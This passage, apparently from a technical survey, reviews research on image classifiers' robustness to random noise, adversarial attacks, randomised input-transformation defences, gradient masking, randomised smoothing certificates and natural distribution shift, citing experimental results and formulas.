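The formula also explains how a network can pass a noise test and fail every attack of the same size. As in Goodfellow's linear example, an ℓ∞ attacker shifts the score much farther than random noise with the same limit. For uniform noise and weights of about equal magnitude, the attacker's shift is $\sqrt{3d}$ times the standard deviation of the shift from noise, or 96 times for CIFAR-10. An attack could therefore succeed even if errors in noise were far too rare to observe. The noise-trained PRBench network of Zhang and colleagues, which was steady in noise but had no accuracy under attack, is thus compatible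 with a flat boundary and doesn't refute the claimed link between the two kinds of error. But robustness to noise gives little protection against an attack unless the noise is much larger than the attack.

### Noisy images and clean images

A classical theorem connects noise errors to nearby errors without assuming a flat boundary. Let $E$ be any error set that contains a share $\mu < 1/2$ of the noisy copies of an image. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that

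$$\text{median distance from a noisy copy to } E \;\le\; -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

with equality when $E$ is everything on one side of a flat plane. Of all error sets with a given error rate, the flat one keeps noisy images farthest from an error. With a 1% error rate at $\sigma = 0.1$, at least half of all noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, whatever the classifier, and at least 99% lie within 0.47.

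The theorem concerns distances from the noisy copies and gives no bound for the clean image. For example, a classifier could be wrong on every point more than 5.7 from a clean CIFAR-10 image and right on every point closer in. At $\sigma = 0.1$, the lengths of the noise cluster so tightly around 5.54 that only about 1% of noisy copies are misclassified. The noisy copies have an error close by, as the theorem requires, but the clean image has none within 5.7. Whether errors under noise imply that clean images are easy to attack therefore depends on the shape of the decision boundary, which only experiments can determine. Randomised smoothing avoids the problem by changing the classifier so that it votes over noisy copies.

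Other researchers have applied this kind of reasoning, known as concentration of measure, to the distribution of natural images. In a highly concentrated distribution, any set that holds a small but fixed share of the probability lies close to almost every other point. If natural images were distributed this way, every imperfect classifier would have errors near most images, and no training method could prevent this.

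*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated from samples how concentrated real image data are, and concluded that concentration is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) describes a large gap between the limit set by concentration and the robustness adversarial training had reached. It also reports that better estimates, which used half-spaces as candidate error sets, strengthened the conclusion. So the impossibility results do not explain why present networks are as fragile as they are. The narrower flat-boundary argument uses a network's known error rate in noise to predict the distance to its errors.

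### Do real networks follow the prediction?

Ford and colleagues tested three CIFAR-10 networks (one trained normally, one on Gaussian noise and one on PGD attacks) and two ImageNet networks (one trained normally and one on noise). For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. If the decision boundary were flat, that error would be 2.33 times the noise level away from the image. For most images, the error PGD found was close to that distance.

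On average, noise training and adversarial training each increased both the noise level a network could tolerate and the distance to its nearest error. Noise training had the larger effect on noise tolerance, and adversarial training had the larger effect on distance. The adversarially trained network deviated most from the line relating the two, with errors farther away than its performance in noise predicts. PGD can miss the nearest error, so some true distances may be shorter than those measured.

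The prediction can be far off for individual images. For one CIFAR-10 image, the flat model predicted an error at a distance of 0.081, but the attack found one at 0.159. For an ImageNet picture of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies were classified as "miniature poodle", which implies a poodle error at 0.246. A targeted attack found one at 0.189. But an attack allowed to reach any wrong class found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024, so even an accurate prediction for one wrong class doesn't rule out a much closer error in another.

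Ford and colleagues also drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and ran 200 steps of PGD from each copy. The median distances from these copies matched theory even better, coming close to the isoperimetric maximum for all five networks. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training increased these distances mostly by lowering the error rate in noise.

These measurements are evidence against the view that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets that noise almost never hits. In the slices that Ford and colleagues drew, an error found with noise and an error found with PGD often belonged to the same connected region. In other slices, the two errors were in different classes.

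### What training on Gaussian noise achieves

If errors on noisy images and vulnerability to attack are linked, training on noise should help against attacks. Ford and colleagues found that it helped moderately, but less than adversarial training. For each training image, they drew a new noise level between zero and a maximum $\sigma$ of 0.1 or 0.4. The table gives the CIFAR-10 networks' accuracy on randomly damaged images. The average excludes Gaussian noise because two of the networks had trained on it.

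| Training | Average over corruptions | Shot noise | Severest fog | Severest loss of contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3% | 59.3% | 76.6% | 85.7% |
| Adversarial | 80.9% | 82.8% | 44.2% | 55.3% |
| Gaussian, σ up to 0.1 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 38.0% | 19.4% |
| Gaussian, σ up to 0.4 | 74.7% | 84.6% | 24.0% | 18.0% |

Both methods made networks much more robust to noise but much less robust to fog and low contrast, which mainly alter the coarse, low-frequency structure of a picture. With the larger noise, the losses outweighed the gains on average. The similar results are some evidence that the two methods change a network in related ways, though neither makes a network robust in general.

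Even the gains on noise can be fragile. A noise-trained ImageNet network was 57% accurate on photographs with the most severe Gaussian noise when researchers added the noise in memory. It was 10% accurate on the published versions of the same noisy photographs, which are stored as JPEG files and look almost identical to a person.

Robustness to noise also generalizes poorly to new images. A CIFAR-10 network trained on noise with $\sigma = 0.15$ classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of noisy test images. At $\sigma = 0.25$ the figures were 99.4% and 62.2%. The errors were spread across many images. For a network trained and tested at $\sigma = 0.1$, about 40% of test images had an error rate of at least one in a thousand, which for a flat decision boundary means an error within a distance of 0.31. These results suggest that noise training gives limited protection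 against attack partly because it doesn't remove the noise errors on new images.

#### The MNIST exception

The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained on ℓ∞ attacks is an exception to this pattern. It resists such attacks very well, but under Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.3$ its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. When random pixels were turned black, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary network.

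The likely reason is that the network learned to threshold each pixel to black or white before doing anything else. MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white already, so a threshold halfway between them erases any change smaller than 0.5. Gaussian noise is unbounded, and at $\sigma = 0.3$ it pushes about 5% of pixels across that threshold, flipping them completely. Thresholding is highly nonlinear, so there is no reason to expect the flat-boundary formula to hold.

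Ford and colleagues recommend measuring error in noise as a quick test of new defences, because several defences that had merely hidden their gradients from attackers did no better in noise than an undefended network. The test can give reason to suspect a defence, but not evidence that it is secure. The MNIST network would fail it despite resisting the attacks it trained on, while a network trained on small noise would pass it and then fail under attack.

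### Measures between the average and the worst case

Average accuracy in noise and accuracy under attack are two ends of a scale, and researchers have proposed measures that lie in between. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, proposed a sliding scale based on a family of norms of the loss. For perturbations $\delta$ drawn at random from the allowed set, the measure is

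$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[L(\theta, x+\delta, y)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}.$$

With $q = 1$, this measure is the average loss used in augmentation. As $q$ grows, rare failures count for more, and the measure approaches the largest loss, ignoring perturbations whose total probability is zero. Suppose the loss is 1 on one perturbation in a million and 0 on the rest. The measure is then 0.000001 at $q = 1$, 0.1 at $q = 6$ and 0.87 at $q = 100$.

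Robey and colleagues point out that this measure is hard to compute during training and that a given value of $q$ has no clear interpretation. They instead set a tolerance $\rho$ and count an image as robust if the classifier is right on at least a fraction $1-\rho$ of random perturbations. Their training method draws many perturbations of each image and minimises the average loss over the worst of them. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

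| Training | Unaltered | Random perturbations | PGD attack | Images correct on at least 99% of perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 91.31% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| Rice and colleagues' norm | 85.07% | 84.41% | 3.24% | 74.76% |
| Robey and colleagues' tolerance | 93.82% | 93.77% | 0.71% | 88.55% |
| PGD | 84.38% | 84.15% | 47.07% | 82.32% |

Training for a tolerance of this kind makes a network reliable under random noise with almost no loss of accuracy, but leaves it as vulnerable to attack as before. The $\sqrt d$ relation explains why. In 3,072 dimensions, a flat boundary can be as close to the input as 4% of the attack radius and still cut off only 1% of an ℓ2 ball of perturbations. Reducing the tolerance to one in a billion only requires moving the boundary out to about 11% of the radius, while tolerating no failures requires the full radius.

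Robey and colleagues prove a similar result for data from two Gaussian classes. For any tolerance above zero, however small, the accuracy that a classifier must give up shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows, but at a tolerance of exactly zero it does not shrink. So in high dimensions, most of the difficulty of moving from noise robustness to attack robustness arises only when the tolerance reaches zero, rather than building up gradually.

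The ranking of these methods also depends on which images are counted. In PRBench, Zhang and colleagues scored only images that a network classified correctly when clean. On that measure, PGD training beat the tolerance method, with 98.01% of images correct on at least 99% of perturbations, against 92.56%. Multiplying by accuracy on clean images reverses the order, giving 82.2% for PGD training and 83.2% for the tolerance method. The PRBench version of the tolerance method also appeared to resist attack, with 33.45% accuracy after 20 steps of PGD, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to zero.

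A hybrid method improved both kinds of robustness. It runs PGD from several starting points and trains on the adversarial example surrounded by the largest region of errors. It reached 86.35% accuracy on clean images and 44.01% under AutoAttack, but one pass over the data took 160 seconds, compared with 30 for ordinary PGD training.

A more recent method uses sampling to connect the two ends of the scale. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, derive a lower bound on the probability that a classifier resists random noise, and show that maximising it leads to a weighted form of adversarial training. The bound is one minus a constant times the average loss in noise, so in principle it has the same optimum as Gaussian augmentation. Their method differs in how it estimates that average. It favours perturbations with high losses when sampling, then corrects for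 the bias by giving each one a weight that falls exponentially with its loss. The method improved robustness to noise in their experiments, but the weights are designed to reduce the influence of the most damaging perturbations, which are the ones an attacker would pick.

### Tests on larger and newer models

Adversarial training also makes larger networks more robust to random noise, while training on noise does not make them robust to attack. PRBench covers ten network designs, including transformers up to ViT-Large, and seven data sets. Training on random perturbations left accuracy under AutoAttack near zero across all of them. Adversarial training improved robustness even to noise far larger than the perturbations allowed during training. On CIFAR-10 with uniform noise of up to 0.12 per pixel value, a PGD-trained network kept 94.85% of its correct answers, compared with 85.32% after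 training on Gaussian noise and 47.07% after ordinary training.

The relation is much weaker for damage other than noise. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) tested 20 ImageNet networks trained on attacks of different types and strengths. Their accuracy on ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted photographs, was a roughly constant fraction of their accuracy on clean photographs, so stronger adversarial training did not improve robustness to corruption after accounting for lower clean accuracy.

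*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 326 publicly available ImageNet models, many of them pre-trained on much larger collections. It divided accuracy under attack and accuracy on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C by clean accuracy, and found no significant rank correlation between the two resulting scores. With that many models, even a correlation of about 0.11 would have been significant. In 11 matched pairs, adversarial training raised the attack score from 0.12 to 0.52, while the corruption score fell from 0.66 to 0.62, a difference that could be due to chance. For transformers pre-trained on a larger data set, the corruption score rose slightly, from 0.69 to 0.75, and the attack score fell slightly, from 0.21 to 0.17.

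One group of 19 models appears to show a sharp conflict between attack and corruption scores. A training recipe with long schedules and heavy augmentation raised the attack score from 0.12 to 0.47 but cut the corruption score from 0.50 to 0.06. A fall that steep is surprising for a recipe meant to improve general performance, and it needs a separate check before anyone relies on it.

None of this contradicts Ford and colleagues' formula, which applies to Gaussian noise. Only three of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C are forms of noise. The others, such as blur, fog and JPEG compression, move an image in particular directions that may be largely unrelated to the direction of the nearest error.

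## Does randomising the input at test time protect a classifier?

A network trained on randomly transformed images still gives the same answer every time it sees the same image, so the attacker has a fixed target. Several defences therefore keep transforming images at random while the classifier is in use. Some resize, crop, recolour or compress each image to disrupt the attacker's perturbation, but they have repeatedly failed against attacks designed with the transformation in mind. Randomised smoothing has the classifier vote over many noisy copies of an image. The vote gives a distance within which no attack can change the answer, though this distance is short.

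### Transforming the image to break the attack

*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) tested five ways of altering ImageNet photographs before classification. The three simplest were cropping and enlarging the image, reducing its colour depth, and JPEG compression. The fourth, total variation minimisation, drops about half of the pixels at random and fills the gaps with the smoothest picture that fits the rest. The fifth, quilting, rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean photographs, so none of the attacker's pixels remain. It chooses each patch at random from the ten closest matches.

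Under an attack that takes repeated gradient steps, accuracy was 43.9% with random crops, 41.0% with total variation minimisation and 33.2% with quilting. A network trained on one-step attacks scored 5.1%. However, the attacker in these tests knew the network but not the transformation. Guo and colleagues argued that randomness would also make an informed attack difficult, because one perturbation would have to work on every version of the image the defence might produce.

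Cihang Xie's team proposed a simpler defence in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017). The defence enlarges a 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 × 330, then pads it to 331 × 331 with the image in a random position. There are about 12,500 possible results, and the network needs no retraining. Iterative attacks computed for one padding were weaker when the padding differed by even one pixel. Combined with an adversarially trained network, the defence came second in a 2017 contest described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018).

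### Gradient masking

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, traced the success of both defences to gradient masking. A defence masks the gradient when it gives the attacker no useful direction to follow, even though harmful perturbations still exist close to the image. PGD then fails to find them, which makes the classifier look robust.

JPEG compression masks the gradient by rounding. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded result, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. To get around this, Athalye and colleagues ran the real compression when computing the network's answer, but computed the gradient as if compression had left the image unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but good enough for an attack that takes many steps.

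Random resizing causes a different problem. The gradient is correct for one version of the image, but the network will see another version next time. The remedy is to average the gradient over many random transformations $t_1, \dots, t_m$, a technique known as expectation over transformation:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(\theta, t(x), y)\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_x L(\theta, t_j(x), y).$$

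The average inside the brackets is the loss that augmentation minimises by adjusting the network. The attacker raises it by adjusting the image.

These two techniques reduced the accuracy of Guo's strongest defence from over 60% to zero, at the smallest attack size that Guo and colleagues had considered. Xie's team had dismissed an attack over many random patterns as computationally impossible, and their own strongest attack had left accuracy at 32.8%. Averaging reduced it to 0.0% with pixel changes of at most 0.031, about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong on all ten of ten random draws. They also examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks broke six of those seven completely and one partly.

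Gradient masking produces symptoms that a tester can look for. A one-step attack may do more damage than an iterative one, an attack that ignores the gradient may beat one that uses it, or a much larger perturbation limit may barely help the attacker. An attack with no perturbation limit should always succeed, because it can turn any image into a picture of something else. If it still fails on some images, the attack is broken.

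### A larger barrage

Later defences used more randomness. In 2019, Raff and colleagues proposed the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which picks several transformations from a pool of 25 kinds, including noise, blurring, colour changes and compression, and applies them in random order. They reported 24 times the robust accuracy of earlier defences. To attack BaRT, they replaced each transformation with a small neural network trained to imitate it, so that every step would have a gradient.

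Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT and found that the imitation networks were poor. Each output pixel depended only on pixels fewer than 11 places away, so the networks could not reproduce a crop that moves parts of the picture much farther. Attacking with exact gradients wherever they existed halved the defence's accuracy. Treating every transformation as if it did nothing also worked better than using the imitations, and left accuracy at 36.5%.

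Sitawarin and colleagues tuned the strengths of a set of transformations to make the defence as robust as possible, then built a stronger attack against it. The table gives accuracies on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Defence | Data | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo's strongest transformation | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Xie's resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% |
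| BaRT, rebuilt | Imagenette | 52.3% | 25.2% |
| Tuned transformations | Imagenette | 70.8% | 6.3% |
| Tuned transformations | CIFAR-10 | 33.8% | 29.9% |

The weaker attack on the tuned defence already averaged gradients over transformations, so averaging alone does not make an evaluation reliable. AutoAttack with averaging was weaker still, leaving 85.5% accuracy on Imagenette and 61.1% on CIFAR-10. High accuracy under AutoAttack is therefore poor evidence that a randomised defence works.

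Averaged attacks also survive processing that is not intended as a defence, such as the resizing and compression that social platforms apply to uploaded pictures. Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, averaged their attack over simulated resizing, compression and screenshots, and changed only a strip covering 22% of the image's height. A detector of AI-generated images that had been nearly perfect then passed many fakes as real. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the share of fakes accepted is 78% in one of the paper's tables and 36% in another.

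### Training for the transformation weakens the defence

In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues asked why such defences keep failing. They first repeated earlier successful attacks without averaging gradients over several random transformations at each step. Against Xie's defence, the original evaluation had used 30,000 gradient computations per image, but plain PGD succeeded on every image with 200. Against Guo's defence, it fooled the classifier on 99.0% of images with 1,000 smaller steps. Each step uses a new random transformation, so a long attack averages over them anyway. Averaging within each step mattered only when the randomness was strong, as with heavy Gaussian noise.

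More randomness might seem to be the answer, but a network must still recognise the images that the defence produces. Designers usually achieve this by augmenting the training data with the same random transformations. Suppose training succeeds completely, so that for every transformation $t$ and every input $x$, including attacked ones,

$$F(t(x)) = F(x).$$

Randomly transforming the input at test time can change a classifier's answers only where the network has not learned to be invariant to that transformation. If the network is fully invariant, the defended classifier gives the same answers as the undefended one, so the transformation provides no protection.

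Gao and colleagues illustrate the conflict with inputs that are single numbers. The two classes are equally common and have normal distributions with standard deviation 1, centred at $+1$ and $-1$. The best undefended classifier goes by the sign of the input. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma$ before classification. Because this shifts every input upwards on average, the old boundary is now in the wrong place. Retraining moves the boundary up by 1, and a majority vote over many draws then removes the remaining randomness. For $\sigma = 1$ and an attacker who can move the input by 0.5, their formulas give these results:

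| Classifier | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Correct answers that survive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Defended, not retrained | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Defended, retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Defended, retrained, majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues use the measure in the last column, and by that measure the defence helps most before the classifier has adapted to it. They prove that in this setting the protection strictly declines as invariance increases. The column before it shows robust accuracy over all inputs, which is never higher than without the defence. The apparent protection in the last column comes from discarding the inputs that the defence itself makes the classifier get wrong.

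Experiments on Imagenette showed the same pattern. Gao and colleagues tested a network on images altered by up to six BaRT transformations, none of which it had seen in training, then fine-tuned it on transformed images. Accuracy on unattacked images rose above 90%, but the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. Fine-tuning had made the network's predictions less sensitive to the transformations, even when the images carried the attacker's perturbation.

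Guo and colleagues had found the opposite, that training on transformed images made their defences much stronger. In that experiment, however, the attacker computed the perturbations against a different network that had not trained on the transformations. Random transformations can still hinder an attacker who does not know them or can submit only a few queries.

### Does the attacker need to be surprised?

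An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly can also exploit the randomness. If a random classifier is right on 99% of draws for some attacked image, it has only a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$) of being right a hundred times in a row. A deterministic classifier gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting the image doesn't help the attacker.

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested whether unpredictability adds to a defence's robustness. They fixed the random seed of three defences, so that each used the same noise for every image, and attacked the fixed and random versions with PGD. One of the three, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into pictures. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88% with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed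 noise pattern and 83% when it alternated between two. With three patterns it matched the fully random version. The other two defences kept practically all their robustness with fixed noise, though smoothing did so only when it used enough copies of the image.

Most of the measured protection therefore came from denoising or from combining several answers. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) broke other defences and similarly concluded that randomness rarely helps when a defence has no principled reason to include it.

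### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) tried to protect a classifier by combining random transformations of the input with predictions from the network's intermediate layers. They gave it four versions of each CIFAR image at once, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side. They shifted each version by up to three pixels, added noise, and slightly changed its contrast and colour. The inspiration was the human eye, which makes small, constant movements and sees most of a scene at low resolution.

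They had also noticed that an attack on a network's final answer barely affects its earlier layers. When an attack makes the network classify a dog as a car, most of the layers still respond to the image as a dog. They therefore trained a simple classifier on each layer and combined the classifiers' answers with a rule that ignores the highest scores for each class, so that one or two fooled layers could not decide the outcome.

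An ensemble of three such models, without adversarial training, scored 71.9% on CIFAR-10 and 48.2% on CIFAR-100 under a version of AutoAttack meant for random defences, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Light adversarial training raised these scores to 78.1% and 51.3%, compared with previous bests of 73.7% and 42.7%. If these figures had held up, a classifier could have reached record robustness with little more than varied inputs and careful voting.

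Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr tested the defence in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024) and found that its randomness and its voting rule both masked the gradient. The first version of their paper reported accuracy close to zero under attack. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found a mistake in the attack. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round applied the 8/255 limit to the change from the previous round's result instead of from the original image. The total change could therefore reach 160/255, enough to obscure the image with noise. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged and corrected the error.

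| Evaluation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper, best model without adversarial training | 71.9% | 48.2% |
| Models from the released code, standard attack | 62% | 48% |
| The same models, corrected adaptive attack | 11% | 14% |
| Fort's own adaptive attack on a stronger model (preliminary) | – | above 20% |

The correction restored some of the defence's accuracy, but far from all of it. The 11% and 14% figures come from 100 test images and from models weaker than the best in the paper, so they do not establish how robust the strongest version is. However, Fort's figure is for a stronger model and is still less than half of what the paper claimed for CIFAR-100.

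Fort also argued that some successful attacks should not count as failures. At a lecture, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of classes. Most people took an altered house for a road and an altered sea for a mountain, as the model had. If such cases are common, benchmarks understate how well the defence matches human vision. However, two very small pictures, shown with a restricted choice of answers, are weak evidence that such cases are common.

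### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives up the hope of confusing the attacker. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter set out its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Take any classifier $f$, add Gaussian noise $\eta$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, and return the class that $f$ would choose most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; \mathbb{P}_{\eta}\big[f(x+\eta) = c\big].$$

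Suppose that $f$ assigns class A to at least a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies of $x$, and assigns any other class to at most a share $p_B$. An attacker who adds a change $\delta$ to $x$ moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies by an ℓ2 distance of $\|\delta\|$. Most of the new cloud overlaps the old one, which limits how quickly the vote shares can change as $\|\delta\|$ grows.

To find the worst case, consider all the regions of input space that could hold a share $p_A$ of the original cloud. The attacker would like class A to occupy the region that loses the most when the cloud moves. By a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, that region is everything on one side of a flat plane perpendicular to $\delta$, on the side the cloud is leaving. Only the noise along $\delta$ then matters, and it is a single normal variable. Moving the cloud by $\|\delta\|$ lowers A's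 share from $p_A$ to no less than

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

By the same argument, the share of any rival class B rises to no more than

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

Class A keeps its lead as long as the first expression is larger than the second. Since $\Phi$ is increasing, one can compare the terms in brackets directly, which gives the safe radius

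$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.99$, the other classes together get at most 1% of the votes, so $p_B \le 0.01$. Because $\Phi^{-1}(0.99) = 2.326$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.01) = -2.326$, the radius is 1.16. No change to the input with an ℓ2 length below 1.16 can change which class wins the vote.

The flat-boundary formula of Ford and colleagues predicts the same distance for an ordinary network but does not guarantee it. The distance is guaranteed for $g$, the classifier that uses voting, and a flat boundary is the worst case. The underlying network $f$ may remain as easy to attack as before.

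#### Why the network needs to handle noise

The guarantee is only useful if $p_A$ is high. Noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ has a standard deviation of half the brightness range, and an ordinary network often misclassifies images this noisy. If it classified 60% of the noisy copies correctly, the radius would be only 0.13. If it chose a wrong class most often, the guarantee would apply to that class instead. Training on Gaussian noise raises $p_A$. In this setting, augmentation does protect against a worst-case attacker, because each noisy copy that the network learns to classify correctly adds a vote for the correct class.

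Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a safe radius of at least a given size. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues reached 71% at the same radius. They removed the noise with a diffusion model before classification, so they did not have to train the classifier on noisy images.

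#### What the guarantee costs

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly, so the defender estimates it from a sample of noisy copies, which leaves some doubt even if every copy gets the same label. If the defender accepts a 0.1% chance of a false guarantee, 100 copies with the same label can certify a radius of at most 1.5σ, and 100,000 copies at most 3.8σ. A radius of 5σ would take about 24 million. Certifying one image can therefore require many thousands of runs of the network, far more than an ordinary prediction needs.

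Lucas and colleagues found that a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier withstood PGD attacks about equally well with fresh or fixed noise once it voted over around five noisy copies of each image. But the proof of robustness applies to the vote over all possible noise, so a defender who always uses the same few noise samples has no guarantee against an attacker who knows them. With fresh noise, an attacker who keeps resubmitting an image with a close vote will eventually get a different answer. Lucas and colleagues measured this effect even with 100 copies per prediction.

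More noise extends the radius for a given $p_A$, but it also hides more of the picture and so lowers $p_A$. This trade-off limits smoothing most severely against ℓ∞ attacks. On CIFAR-10, the usual limit of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 change of 1.74. Certifying that distance with $\sigma = 0.5$ requires the network to misread no more than about one noisy copy in 4,000. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the same limit allows an ℓ2 change of 12.2. Even if the network classified 100,000 noisy copies identically, certifying that distance would take noise with a standard deviation of 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white. A certified radius of 0.5 on such a photograph covers an ℓ∞ change of only a third of one brightness level.

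These sizes explain an apparent contradiction in the results of Gao and colleagues, who also found that noise training made smoothed classifiers easier to attack. Their attacker could change every pixel by 8/255, about ten times the safe radius in the worked example, which is too far for the proof to apply.

Using a different noise distribution would not remove the difficulty. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that any noise able to guarantee a fixed ℓ∞ radius for every possible classifier must have a standard deviation that grows in proportion to the square root of the number of pixel values, so in a large enough image the noise obscures the content.

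A certificate also covers only the changes it was computed for, so a classifier certified against pixel changes may still fail under a small rotation. Cullen, Montague and colleagues warn in *Position* that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes, and that the word "guaranteed" can create a security risk if users expect more protection than the proof provides.

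## Do models that cope with natural distribution shift also resist attack?

Most of the altered images so far were ordinary test photographs that a program rotated, tinted, blurred or attacked. When someone modifies existing images like this to test a model, researchers call the change synthetic distribution shift. In use, images also differ from the training data in ways that nobody designed. They may come from a new camera, show an object from an odd angle, or be drawings instead of photographs. Researchers call this natural distribution shift.

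Across large collections of models, how well a model copes with natural distribution shift is nearly unrelated to how well it resists attack. Some training methods link the two, but whether making a model more resistant to attack helps or hurts under natural shift depends on the shift. Adversarial training tends to help with drawings and with small differences between video frames, but tends to hurt when objects appear against new backgrounds or from new viewpoints.

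### High and low frequencies

Gains are uneven even among synthetic corruptions. Ford and colleagues found that noise training and adversarial training make a network more accurate on noisy images but less accurate on foggy or low-contrast ones. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explains this in terms of frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the image and carry the coarse layout, while high-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next and carry fine detail.

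Photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it mainly obscures fine detail. A network trained on noisy images learns to rely less on that detail and more on coarse structure, which fog and loss of contrast alter. The table gives accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, averaged over five severities.

| Training | All 15 corruptions | Shot noise | Gaussian blur | Fog | Low contrast |
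|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 68% | 73% | 90% | 82% |
| Gaussian noise | 83% | 92% | 79% | 72% | 57% |
| Adversarial | 81% | 83% | 82% | 73% | 77% |
| AutoAugment | 86% | 78% | 88% | 95% | 95% |

To test the explanation, Yin and colleagues added one wave at a time to each image and measured the error rate for every frequency. If $U_{i,j}$ is a wave pattern of length 1, the altered image is

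$$\tilde X_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j},$$

where $r$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random and $v$ sets the length of the change. On CIFAR-10 they used $v = 4$ and 1,000 test images. In a colour channel of 32 × 32 pixels, that changes a typical value by 0.125, four times the usual attack limit of 8/255.

The ordinary network was highly sensitive to every frequency except the lowest. Noise training and adversarial training made networks much more robust at high frequencies and somewhat less robust at the lowest ones. Random noise restricted to a band of frequencies gave the same result. When the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the other two.

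However, frequency does not explain everything. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise that had the same strength as fog at each frequency. The network became more robust to single low-frequency waves but less accurate in actual fog. At the middle severity its accuracy was 81.2%, compared with 93.9% for the ordinary network, and at the highest severity 46.3%, compared with 74.3%. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies, because they contain little of a photograph's content, but cannot ignore the low frequencies that contain most of it.

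AutoAugment did best overall, even after the researchers removed its brightness and contrast operations, which the benchmark also contains. It mixes many kinds of transformation, so it doesn't push the network towards one end of the spectrum. But in the PixMix experiments, CIFAR-10 networks trained with AutoAugment were slightly easier to attack than those trained with ordinary crops and flips.

In the same analysis, PGD's perturbations against the ordinary network were spread about evenly over the frequencies, so they had a much larger share of fine detail than a photograph does. Against the adversarially trained network, the perturbations had a spectrum like that of natural images. Filtering out fine detail does not protect the ordinary network, though several failed defences tried this with JPEG compression. The network is fragile at almost every frequency, so an attacker who cannot use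 the high ones can use lower ones instead.

An attacker may not need to know anything about the network. Adding one suitable wave pattern with an L2 norm of 24 to the images cut an ImageNet network's accuracy to below 10%, although people could still recognise the pictures.

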